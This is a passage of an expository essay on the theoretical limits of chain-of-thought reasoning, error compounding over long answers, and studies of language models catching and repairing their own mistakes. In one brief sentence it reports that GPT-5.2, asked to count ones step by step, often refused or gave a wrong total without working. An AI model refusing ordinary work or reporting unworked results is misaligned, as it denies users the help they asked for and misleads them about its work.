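The two restrictions give different results for parity. Under BAPO, parity needs no chain, because a one-bit summary of the first part ("even so far" or "odd so far") is enough. Majority is hard under BAPO because the summary would have to include a count, but an attention head that averages over all the bits can compute directly whether more than half are ones, if its numbers are precise enough. Parity, majority, median and multiplication are all in TC0, so none of these results shows that a log-precision transformer needs a long chain for them. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a different model of attention would allow much shorter chains that a network could still learn.

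Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the bounds describe commercial models. Tomlinson and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 all three BAPO problems at sizes up to 101, with 500 instances of each size. Accuracy fell quickly to chance with reasoning turned off but was nearly perfect with it on, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the input. This growth alone doesn't show that the tokens were necessary, since a model may write more about longer inputs. But on problems that are easy under BAPO, such as finding the largest number in a list, the models used far fewer tokens, and token use often levelled off.

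Limiting the length of reasoning also lowered accuracy. With hidden reasoning off and visible working limited to 50 or 100 words, GPT-5.2 recovered only part of the lost accuracy on triplet matching and reachability. With 200 words, it did almost perfectly even at the largest problem size, so its usual reasoning chains were much longer than necessary.

### Slightly longer chains solve more problems

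Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that no modest length, such as n tokens, is enough for everything a transformer can do. For any reasonable length r(n) that is at least n, and any ε above zero, a transformer can solve problems with about r(n)^(1+ε) tokens that it can't solve with about r(n). For example, it can solve some problems with n^1.01 tokens that it can't solve with any fixed multiple of n. The theorem assumes log precision and the same idealised attention as Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation, but no unproved conjecture.

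The proof starts from a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. Combined with the simulations in both directions, this shows that a model can solve more problems with n⁹ tokens than with n. To close the gap between n and n⁹, Le and colleagues padded the input with meaningless symbols.

Suppose, for contradiction, that n² tokens were no more powerful than n. Take any problem solvable with n³ tokens, and pad its input with asterisks to a length of about n^1.5. Since n³ is the square of the padded length, the assumption implies that a chain proportional to that length, n^1.5, would be enough. A model can write the asterisks itself, using another n^1.5 tokens, so it could solve the original problem with fewer than n² tokens. This means n³ tokens would be no more powerful than n². Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5 and then to 9, which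 contradicts the first result.

The theorem guarantees that such problems exist, but it doesn't identify any that people care about. It also doesn't cover chains shorter than the input.

### What is left when the chain is erased

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that any circuit of constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. Its main theorem is that if an experimenter replaces a trained model's finished chain of thought with something that doesn't depend on what the chain said, such as a row of dots or a copy of the question, the model's accuracy is at most the ceiling, however its developers trained it. This follows because inserting the replacement and running one last pass is itself a computation of constant depth and polynomial size.

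A second theorem shows that if a shallow circuit could produce chains almost indistinguishable from the model's own, the model's accuracy could be only slightly above the ceiling. So on a task with a low ceiling, the tokens of a successful chain have to build on each other in a number of rounds that grows with the input.

To test this, He and colleagues needed a task with a known ceiling on accuracy. They chose a version of the permutation task that uses only the 60 "even" rearrangements of five objects, those that can be made with an even number of swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ in a slightly stronger sense than the usual one, the ceiling for a shallow circuit approaches 1/60, the accuracy of guessing, as the list gets longer.

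A shallow circuit couldn't solve even a tenth of the cases, because any list can be disguised as a random one. To do this, one inserts a random rearrangement followed by its reverse between each pair of neighbouring instructions, then merges each instruction with the insertions next to it. The new list looks completely random, but the original's result can be worked out from the new list's result. A circuit that beat guessing even slightly on random lists could therefore solve every list, by working on many disguised copies and combining the results statistically.

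He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write the running result after each instruction. The models answered correctly at every test length, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers replaced this chain of results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with a predicted 1.7%. Models also trained with reinforcement learning scored 71% to 80% on lists of 32 instructions with their chains, and about 1.7% without them.

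Other models had to answer without a chain of thought, although their training included the correct running result at every position. On long lists, two-layer models could follow about the first 8 instructions, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110.

The agreement is impressive, but the theory doesn't explain all the results. Four-layer models did no better than chance when they had to write only every second running result, or fewer. Models of the same depth could follow about 30 instructions in a single pass, so combining two at a time was well within their capacity, and the failure must have come from training.

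The same applies to a test of open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain, each model scored at most 3%, even on lists of four rotations. The ceiling theorem is about long lists and does not apply to lists of four. The models did equally badly on two easier versions of the task, for which the ceiling is 100%. Even with its full chain, the largest model got only 29% right on lists of eight.

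### What the proofs leave out

A proof that a transformer can do something usually works by choosing its weights by hand. This shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them, as Merrill and Sabharwal say about their own simulation. An upper bound on what a transformer can do with any weights, however, also applies to trained models.

The gap can be large, as in one of the easier tasks from He and colleagues' experiments, which combines even rearrangements of four objects with a five-position counter. A shallow circuit can solve it perfectly, but small transformers trained without a chain of thought reached only 25% accuracy on lists of 128. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on counting and guessed the rest.

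A model may not carry out a procedure even when it can. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and asked it to count ones step by step in its visible answer, it often refused or gave a wrong total without working through the steps. With hidden reasoning on, it solved the problem almost perfectly.

The constructions also produce every token correctly, and none of these theorems includes an error rate. In the simulated Turing machine's log, one wrong move would shift the tape head for the rest of the run. A trained model picks tokens by probability and sometimes picks the wrong one, so a chain that is long enough in theory may be too long to get right in practice.

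### Limits that apply to every computer

Some limits remain however well a model is trained. If a problem is outside P, no chain of polynomial length can solve every instance. One such problem is working out which player can force a win from a given position in chess generalised to boards of any size. NP-hard problems, which include many scheduling and routing puzzles, are also outside P if P ≠ NP. No chain of any length can solve every instance of the halting problem.

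These limits apply equally to ordinary computers. If a computer can solve a problem in t steps, a transformer can solve it using about t tokens. In the other direction, a computer can simulate a transformer that generates t tokens from an input of length n in about (n + t)² steps. So a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm exactly when a transformer can solve it with a polynomially long chain of thought.

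A second group of limits comes from finite memory. In the theorems, the text can grow without bound and the precision can grow slowly with it, but a real model has a fixed context window, the most text it can process at once. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries about 17 bits, so the whole window holds about half a megabyte. If every step of a computation has to stay in the window, the model runs out of room after at most 256,000 steps.

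A model can carry out longer computations by replacing its old working with a summary. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* gives constructions in which an ordinary chain needs room for about six tokens per step of the computation. With summaries, the room needed depends on how much memory the computation uses instead of how many steps it takes. A model that summarises perfectly is still limited to problems that fit in its window, just as any other computer with half a megabyte of memory is limited to problems that fit in that memory.

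## The argument that small errors compound

Unlike the constructions in the previous section, trained models sometimes write wrong tokens, and LeCun argues that these errors compound over a long answer. He presented the argument in March 2023 at an NYU debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) cites his slides from that event.

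In his 2024 Harvard slides, LeCun illustrates his formula, (1 − e)^n, with a tree of all possible token sequences that contains a smaller tree of correct answers. Each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree. He cites Dziri and colleagues for support, who had proved a more general result that allows for recovery from mistakes.

### From error rate to length

Let ε be the per-step error rate, the probability that a model gets one step wrong when all earlier steps are right. If ε is the same at every step, the probability of n correct steps in a row is (1 − ε)^n. If ε is 1%, this probability is 37% for 100 steps and 0.7% for 500. For a 50% chance of getting 1,000 steps in a row right, ε has to be about 0.07%, or about one mistake every 1,400 steps.

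Solving for n gives the 50% horizon, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to one half:

H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε.

An error rate of 1% gives a horizon of 69 steps, 0.1% gives 693, and 0.01% gives 6,931.

Sinha and colleagues used this formula to argue that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly extend the length of task a model can do. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step gains less than one percentage point, so its progress would seem to have stalled on a test of single steps, but it can do tasks ten times as long. If accuracy starts at 50% per step, the horizon doubles at 71%, then again at 84%, 92% and 96%, so each doubling takes a smaller gain than the last. Compounding alone therefore doesn't put a ceiling on length. LeCun's conclusion also requires ε to stop falling well above zero, and he gives no reason for this in the slides.

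The formula also depends on what counts as a correct answer. If a correct answer must contain no mistakes, then (1 − e)^n is the probability of flawless working, and a model that makes a mistake and then corrects it has failed. If the answer only has to end in the right result, a token counts as an error only when no continuation could still reach that result. That hardly ever happens before the model commits to a final answer, so e would be close to zero for most tokens. LeCun's argument relies on the strict definition to make e large, but people care about whether the final result is right.

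### Adding recovery

Dziri and colleagues proved one result about width and another about depth. For width, they considered a model that does n separate sub-calculations and then combines the results without error. Long multiplication by an n-digit number works this way, with n multiplications by a single digit followed by an addition. If each sub-calculation independently goes wrong with probability ε, all n are right with probability (1 − ε)^n. If any are wrong, the final answer is right only when the errors happen to cancel, which is rare. With ε = 1%, the chance of success is about 82% for a 20-digit multiplier and 37% for a 100-digit one.

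For depth, they considered a model that repeats one operation n times, each time on the previous result. Let s_n be the probability that the result is right after n steps. Let c be an upper bound on the recovery rate, the probability that a model returns to a correct state after a mistake. There are two ways for the result to be right after step n:

- It was right before, and the model made no mistake. This has probability (1 − ε)s_(n−1).
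- It was wrong before, and this step put it right. This has probability at most c(1 − s_(n−1)).

Adding the two gives

s_n ≤ (1 − ε − c)s_(n−1) + c.

The next step is to find the value s* that this recursion leaves unchanged. Setting s* = (1 − ε − c)s* + c gives s* = c/(c + ε). Subtracting s* from both sides of the recursion then gives

s_n − s* ≤ (1 − ε − c)(s_(n−1) − s*).

So every step multiplies the distance from s* by at most 1 − ε − c, which is between 0 and 1 if c + ε is less than 1. The first step is right with probability 1 − ε, so after n steps

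s_n ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)^(n−1) × (1 − ε − c/(c + ε)).

As n grows, the second term vanishes and c/(c + ε) remains. Dziri and colleagues give the full bound in their appendix, but the informal version in their main text leaves out this constant. Taken literally, the informal version would mean that the probability of success falls to zero however well a model recovers from errors. With ε = c = 1% and 100 steps, the informal bound is 7%, while the full bound is 57%. The omission doesn't affect the proof, and they state the correct limit in the same sentence.

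With ε = 1%, the full bound gives these maximum success rates:

| Recovery rate c | 100 steps | 500 steps | Limit for long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

With the same error rate, a long answer has almost no chance of being right in the first row but could be right nine times out of ten in the last. The long-run limit depends only on the ratio of c to ε, so cutting ε to 0.1% while c stays at 1% also raises the limit to 91%. These figures are upper bounds, and a model reaches them only if it recovers from errors at rate c.

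### Is recovery negligible?

Dziri and colleagues still concluded that long tasks almost always fail, because they assumed that c is much smaller than ε. In their model, recovery means getting the right result by accident after starting from a wrong one. If mistakes are spread evenly over K possible values, c is about ε/K. With a thousand possible values, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, whatever ε is.

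That reasoning works for a system whose only input is its latest result. A language model writing a chain of thought still has the question and all its earlier working in its input. It can compare one line with the line before and write a correction if they disagree. The proof doesn't rule this out, since the theorem holds for any c, but the estimate ε/K doesn't account for it.

Even accidental recovery was not always rare in their own experiments. They call a step a "restoration error" when its value is right but the model derived it incorrectly, which can happen only if an earlier value was wrong. This is the event whose probability c bounds. They found a high proportion of restoration errors in logic puzzles and in the dynamic programming problem, and attributed them to memorised answers. If so, c was larger than they estimated on two of their three tasks, although this kind of recovery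 wouldn't help with unfamiliar problems.

Sawtell-Rickson recounts that Lex Fridman raised a similar objection in his 2024 interview with LeCun, asking whether training might make generated text correct itself or drift back towards the truth. An outside checker can also raise c. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* gives the example of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs and can reject a bad step so that the model tries again. If such repairs succeeded only half the time, the limit at ε = 1% would be 98%. Neither formula predicts how often models catch their mistakes without a checker, so that has to be measured.

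### Errors that breed errors

To test whether ε is constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns each of a set of common five-letter words a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model gets a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no outside knowledge or planning, so the model can fail only by carrying out a known procedure incorrectly.

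Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, so ε was not constant.

The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning. They argue that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

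Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns of error-free history, but they did worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. They also worked through each turn without referring back to their earlier answers, which may have helped, since deleting the history improved the other models' performance.

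It's tempting to conclude that self-conditioning makes (1 − ε)^n too optimistic. But the probability of a flawless run is always the product

(1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)…(1 − ε_n),

where ε_i is the error rate at step i when all earlier steps were right. This is true whether or not errors are independent, and nothing that happens after the first mistake affects it. Self-conditioning starts after the first mistake, so it can't make flawless runs any rarer. It does make recovery harder, and it hurts in tasks where a few errors are tolerable. The harm from length alone, however, raises ε_i and makes success fall faster than exponentially.

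For a given average error rate, flawless runs are more common when mistakes cluster in a few runs. Suppose a model makes an average of one mistake per 100 steps. If the mistakes are independent, 37% of 100-step runs are flawless. If one run in ten contains ten mistakes and the rest contain none, 90% are flawless.

### Measured decay

Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, used 6,000 trials to measure how success falls with depth. They gave five models three kinds of task, testing each model 40 times per task at each of ten depths, from 5 to 50 steps. One task is to rotate and shift the contents of a 3 × 3 grid. Another is to update seven variables that must hold different digits. In the third, ten agents form alliances and rivalries, and the model has to work out any other links that each new one implies.

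Chapra and colleagues fitted a constant accuracy per step to each model's results. These are the highest values for each task, with the horizons that follow from the formula:

| Task | Model | Accuracy per step | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliances and rivalries | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 86.3% | 4.7 steps |
| Grid | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 93.0% | 9.6 steps |
| Seven variables | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.7% | 53 steps |

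The same model's horizon differs by a factor of 11 between the first and last rows. The 4.7-step figure is an extrapolation, because the shortest problems had 5 steps. Claude solved 35% of those, while the fitted curve predicts 48%.

The curves are not all exponential either. On the grid task, Claude's accuracy fell from 58% at 5 steps to 15% at 15, but stayed between 8% and 20% up to 50 steps, where the fitted curve predicts less than 3%. Dziri and colleagues' formula produces this shape when c is above zero. The plateau could also mean that some long problems happened to be easy. About a fifth of Claude's correct answers on this task followed a wrong intermediate step, and Chapra and colleagues interpret these answers as lucky guesses.

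They acknowledge that errors aren't independent, and argue that the true decay must therefore be faster than their curve. This doesn't follow because, as explained above, if one mistake is fatal, later mistakes make no difference. A more serious weakness is the choice of models. All five were well behind the best of 2026, and none was a dedicated reasoning model.

In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five small open-weight reasoning models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, finding the parity of a string of bits, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Problem sizes ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 problems of each size.

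On all four tasks, Laber and colleagues described the success rate by an exponential curve that falls towards a floor. Its decay scale is the problem size at which the gap between the curve and the floor has shrunk to 37% of its starting value. These are the scales from the version of the curve that predicted held-out data better:

| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion | 32 billion | 70 billion |
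|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 26 | 67 | 131 | 212 | 363 |
| Brackets | 27 | 42 | 39 | 45 | 34 |

For addition, the scale grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, so a list ten times as long requires a model about 28 times as large. The implied error rate per number falls from about 4% to 0.3%. For brackets, the scale barely changes. The smallest models often gave no answer to long bracket problems, and the larger ones did better largely because they gave one, which was right about half the time, as a guess would be.

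A good exponential fit doesn't prove that errors are compounding. Success also decayed on the task of reading out one item, which needs no long chain of dependent steps. Some failures may be due to the token budget, because a chain of thought still unfinished after 75,000 tokens counted as wrong.

The fit is also hard to reconcile with LeCun's assumption of a constant risk of error per token. Doubling the size of a problem typically made correct answers only 1.3 to 1.9 times as long. With a constant risk per token, success should therefore have fallen more slowly than exponentially with problem size.

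### No errors at all

A 50% horizon is a lenient standard for a calculator or a safety system. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) proposes the zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model gets every problem right. For multiplication, Sato defines size as the larger of the two numbers. A horizon of 42 means that the model correctly multiplied every pair of numbers up to 42 but made at least one mistake when the larger number was 43.

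Two models with the same average accuracy can have different zero-error horizons. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but their horizons were 33 and 42. A more accurate model can also have a shorter horizon. Qwen2.5-3B got 79.3% right and Qwen2.5-1.5B got 75.9%, but their horizons were 15 and 20. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 126 in multiplication and first failed at 127 × 82, where it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414. Its horizon for parity was 4, because it gave the wrong answer for the five-bit string 11000.

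Sato's main tests asked models for the answer alone, without written steps. The results still matter for compounding, because a chain of thought consists of many small calculations of this kind. The models always output their most likely token in these tests, so they would repeat the same mistakes when given the same prompt. Under those conditions, the 72-billion-parameter model would get through any number of products up to 42 × 42 without error, and would fail every time on a chain containing one of the products it gets wrong. An average accuracy of 98.6% suggests that a chain of 50 random products would be right about 49% of the time, but this estimate can be badly wrong for a given chain because the errors occur only on particular products.

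One mistake on a small problem can also reduce the horizon from 100 to 9, as Sato points out. The horizon is useful as a warning but is a poor measure of how a model will do on most long tasks.

### What determines the rate

Many of these measurements show something close to exponential decay, as LeCun predicted. But his conclusion that it can't be fixed without a major redesign holds only if the rate of decay is built into the architecture, and the rate varies enormously between models that all generate one token at a time.

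Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not handle more than six. R1, the reasoning version of the same network, handled more than 100, so the improvement came from training and from being able to write out the steps. Among the other reasoning models of September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the simple formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per step.

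This task is unusually forgiving because a model can add the numbers in groups instead of one after another, so 2,176 steps need not require a reasoning depth of 2,176. On other tasks, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues for an architectural ceiling of about 19 to 28 steps in open-weight models.

The error rate can change with the prompt even when the model stays the same. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of Chapra and colleagues' 15-step alliance problems with the standard prompt and 20% when the prompt marked each agent's position with a numbered slot, though the test had only 20 problems. Sato's zero-error horizon for Qwen2.5-14B ranged from 26 to 43 depending on how the prompt worded the same multiplication.

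## Whether models can catch and repair their own mistakes

The bound Dziri and colleagues proved allows long answers to be correct if a model recovers from its mistakes often enough. In 2023 and 2024, the evidence suggested that models did not recover often enough.

### Asking a model to check its answer

Huang and colleagues had each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and then use the review to answer again. The model could go through this cycle twice. The tests included GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

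| Model and test | First answer | After two unaided reviews | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model had the right answer. Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction with this kind of help. But this help prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice test it also lets the model rule out wrong options.

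Reviewing gets riskier as a model gets better. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the probability that a review spoils a right answer, and r the probability that it repairs a wrong one. Reviewing helps on average only if

(1 − a)r > af.

GPT-4 gets 95.5% of GSM8K problems right before review, so reviewing its answers raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers repaired is more than 21 times the share of right answers spoiled. If reviews spoiled 5% of the right answers, accuracy would fall even if they repaired every wrong one.

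Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their reasoning was correct. The wording of the review prompt also affected accuracy. After one review, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 43.5% when it was asked to report any serious problems, but only to 58% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. Some of the drop therefore came from models finding faults because they were asked to find them.

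Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a solution, judge it in a separate query, and try again if it judged the solution wrong, for up to 15 rounds. In one comparison, an ordinary program did the judging instead. In another, they asked GPT-4 the same question 25 times and had the program pick out a correct answer if there was one. The tasks were Game of 24 (combine four numbers to make 24), graph colouring (colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match), Blocksworld (plan how to restack some blocks), and a version of Blocksworld with disguised names.

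| Task (100 problems each) | One attempt | GPT-4 checks | Program checks | 25 guesses, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% |

Self-checking helped on ordinary Blocksworld and hurt on the other three tasks. In the "program checks" column, GPT-4 received feedback only on whether its answer was right or wrong. More detailed feedback made little difference except on ordinary Blocksworld, where accuracy reached 87% when the feedback also included the first faulty step.

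Hopes for self-checking had rested partly on complexity theory, because checking a colouring only requires looking at each link once, while finding one can take a long search. Stechly and colleagues argued that this difference is irrelevant to a system that works by approximate retrieval, which means producing text that resembles its training data. Such a system retrieves something that looks like a verdict instead of carrying out the checking procedure, and this is no easier than retrieving something that looks like a solution.

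Their measurements fit this argument for graph colouring. GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, but it also rejected 93% of the incorrect ones, so its verdicts carried almost no information. A checker that rejected every colouring would have scored 76%, and GPT-4 scored 72%. The argument from retrieval fails for Game of 24, where GPT-4 solved only 5% of the puzzles but accepted 79% of correct expressions and only 10% of incorrect ones. Checking was much easier than solving, as complexity theory would suggest.

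### Rewarding only the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero. The company started with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model trained to predict text, and used only reinforcement learning, without first giving it worked solutions to imitate.

At each training step, the model wrote 16 chains of thought for each of 32 questions. A program compared every final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer between the right tags, but not for the content of its reasoning.

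The method compares the chains for the same question with one another. If chain i gets reward r_i, its score is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful chain scores +1.73 and each failed one −0.58. Training then makes every token in the successful chains more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, with limits on how much the model can change in one step. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong contribute nothing to training.

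Rewarding right answers can teach a model to repair its mistakes without anyone labelling mistakes or corrections. Among chains of reasoning that contain a mistake, those in which the model repairs it are more likely to end in the right answer, so training reinforces repair. In effect, the model generates the corrections data that Kambhampati and colleagues had said it would need. But the same reward also reinforces chains without mistakes, so a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at repairing them.

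R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its reasoning chains grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model rechecked its work and tried alternative approaches more often. In one chain from the middle of training, it stopped partway through an equation and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." About four fifths of the way through training, the researchers doubled the maximum length from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. Both accuracy and length jumped, which suggests that the earlier limit had been restricting the model's performance.

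Such behaviour appeared before reinforcement learning, although Guo and colleagues presented it as emerging from that training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 Base on 500 maths questions, before any reinforcement learning, and found many instances of "wait", "aha" and "verify the problem". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites several other studies that found self-correction in models with no such training. Reinforcement learning made the behaviour much more common, and *SRPO* (2025) reports the same gradual rise in another group's training run.

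Language models' ability to correct themselves may rest on more than a verbal habit. According to *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), models carry an internal signal, separate from the probabilities they assign to tokens, that predicts which of their errors they can correct. The paper's hypothesis is that reasoning models have learned to backtrack in response to this signal.

Reasoning models are also much better at finding mistakes, which Huang and colleagues identified as the bottleneck. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave models a faulty chain of thought and asked them to find the first wrong step. The table includes two versions of Qwen3-30B, one trained to reason at length ("Thinking") and one not ("Instruct").

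| Subject of the faulty chain | GPT-4 | o3 | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing bracket sequences | 17% | 89% | 15% | 38% |
| Logical deduction | 41% | 83% | 57% | 77% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44% | 91% | 76% | 76% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62% | 92% | 83% | 84% |
| Sorting words | 35% | 64% | 3% | 51% |

o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, beat GPT-4 by a wide margin on every task, but the two differ in much more than training for reasoning. The Qwen3 pair is a closer comparison. There the gain is large on three tasks and close to nothing on the other two.

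### Planting errors in a chain

Testing whether a model can find a mistake in someone else's work is easier than testing whether it can recover from its own. To test recovery, von Recum and colleagues used nine open-weight reasoning models that had all solved the same 600 competition maths problems. They cut each reasoning chain at one of five points, tampered with it, and had the model that wrote it continue from there eight times. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

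Researchers tampered with chains of reasoning in seven ways, some of them harmless. They added a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact, a paragraph from Wikipedia, or the start of a chain about an unrelated topic. In one problem about a two-digit number, they inserted a false rule about multiplying by 9. The model's next words were "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and it went back to the question.

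Most models passed nearly every time on maths, science and logic problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early tampering did more harm than late tampering. The two strongest models stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps, with some of their own reasoning between one step and the next.

Models use more tokens when they recover from a mistake. After a wrong step was added to their reasoning, eight of the nine main models wrote between 9% and 32% more than they had originally. The exception, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a correct added step, so repair can't be the reason. Irrelevant text lengthened the reasoning more than incorrect maths did, with a Wikipedia paragraph adding at least 53%, and 665% for the smallest model.

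Having another model paraphrase the chain so far lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though the paraphrase kept the chain's content. Most models then wrote much shorter chains. The paraphrases had removed most expressions of doubt, and the models seem to have copied the confident style and checked less. Normally about 15% of sentences in these chains express doubt about what came before, but after a paraphrase only about 8% did. This is a version of the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found, though in their experiments the models picked up errors rather than a manner of working.

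A second study seems to disagree. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first part of a GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. In one condition they corrupted an equation, for example by writing 42 + 14 = 54. These are the accuracies on 100 problems:

| Model | Correct start | Start with an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
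| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The small models usually used the wrong number and calculated correctly from there. Other kinds of corruption did less harm. A change of units lowered scores by nine percentage points on average, and missing steps lowered them by two.

Training probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The small models that collapsed in the second study were ordinary chat models, whereas all the models in the first had been trained in long reasoning. DeepSeek trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to imitate R1, and that version passed 94% of the time in one of von Recum and colleagues' tests, with tampering 30% of the way through. The ordinary version lost more than a third of its accuracy in Aravindan and Kejriwal's test.

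Other differences between the designs also favored recovery in von Recum and colleagues' study. They used only problems that every model could solve, and the model continued its own chain, which was long and already contained many checks. Aravindan and Kejriwal gave the model a few lines of a partial solution to complete, so a model that follows instructions has some reason to accept them. They point out that their chains had only 3 to 10 steps and that they did not separate the effect of training from that of size. Someone would have to give both kinds of model the same test to determine how much each factor matters.

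### Planted errors and natural ones

If a model makes a mistake because it misunderstands something, it will still have that misunderstanding when it checks its work. It should more easily notice an arithmetic slip that another system has planted.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recover from planted errors and from their own. When they planted arithmetic errors in GSM8K chains, three models distilled from R1 gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, even though the chain had ended with a wrong result. With no planted error, chains that ended wrong almost always led to wrong answers. The 8-billion-parameter model ended 17.5% of its chains wrong and corrected only about one in nine of those in its final answer. The other models did no better. These figures leave out mistakes that a model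 fixed before the end of its chain, but Phan and colleagues observed that such repairs were also rare, and that correct answers mostly followed chains that had been correct throughout.

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight reasoning models did between reaching a first answer to a maths problem and committing to it. Over 90% of the models' checks during this stage confirmed the first answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking used between 17% and 48% of all tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. When Kang and colleagues trained ordinary models on reasoning chains with more checking, accuracy rose by about four points, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

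A second look makes the models slightly better here, whereas it made them worse in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The improvement comes at accuracies where the inequality above allows few correct answers to be changed to wrong ones. Kang and colleagues' count also begins at the first complete answer, so it excludes every error that a model caught before giving that answer.

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that sudden changes of approach within a reasoning chain are rare and tend to go with lower accuracy. I would expect selection alone to explain some of this link, since a model is more likely to change its approach when the current one is failing. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found, across 15,282 chains from 15 models, that training for reasoning increases self-correction, but that the behaviours it increases are not the ones most closely associated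 with right answers.

### Is the written check doing the work?

Sceptics have a deeper objection, which is that the text of a chain of thought may have little to do with how the model arrives at its answer. If so, the words "wait, let me check" are no evidence that the model is checking anything.

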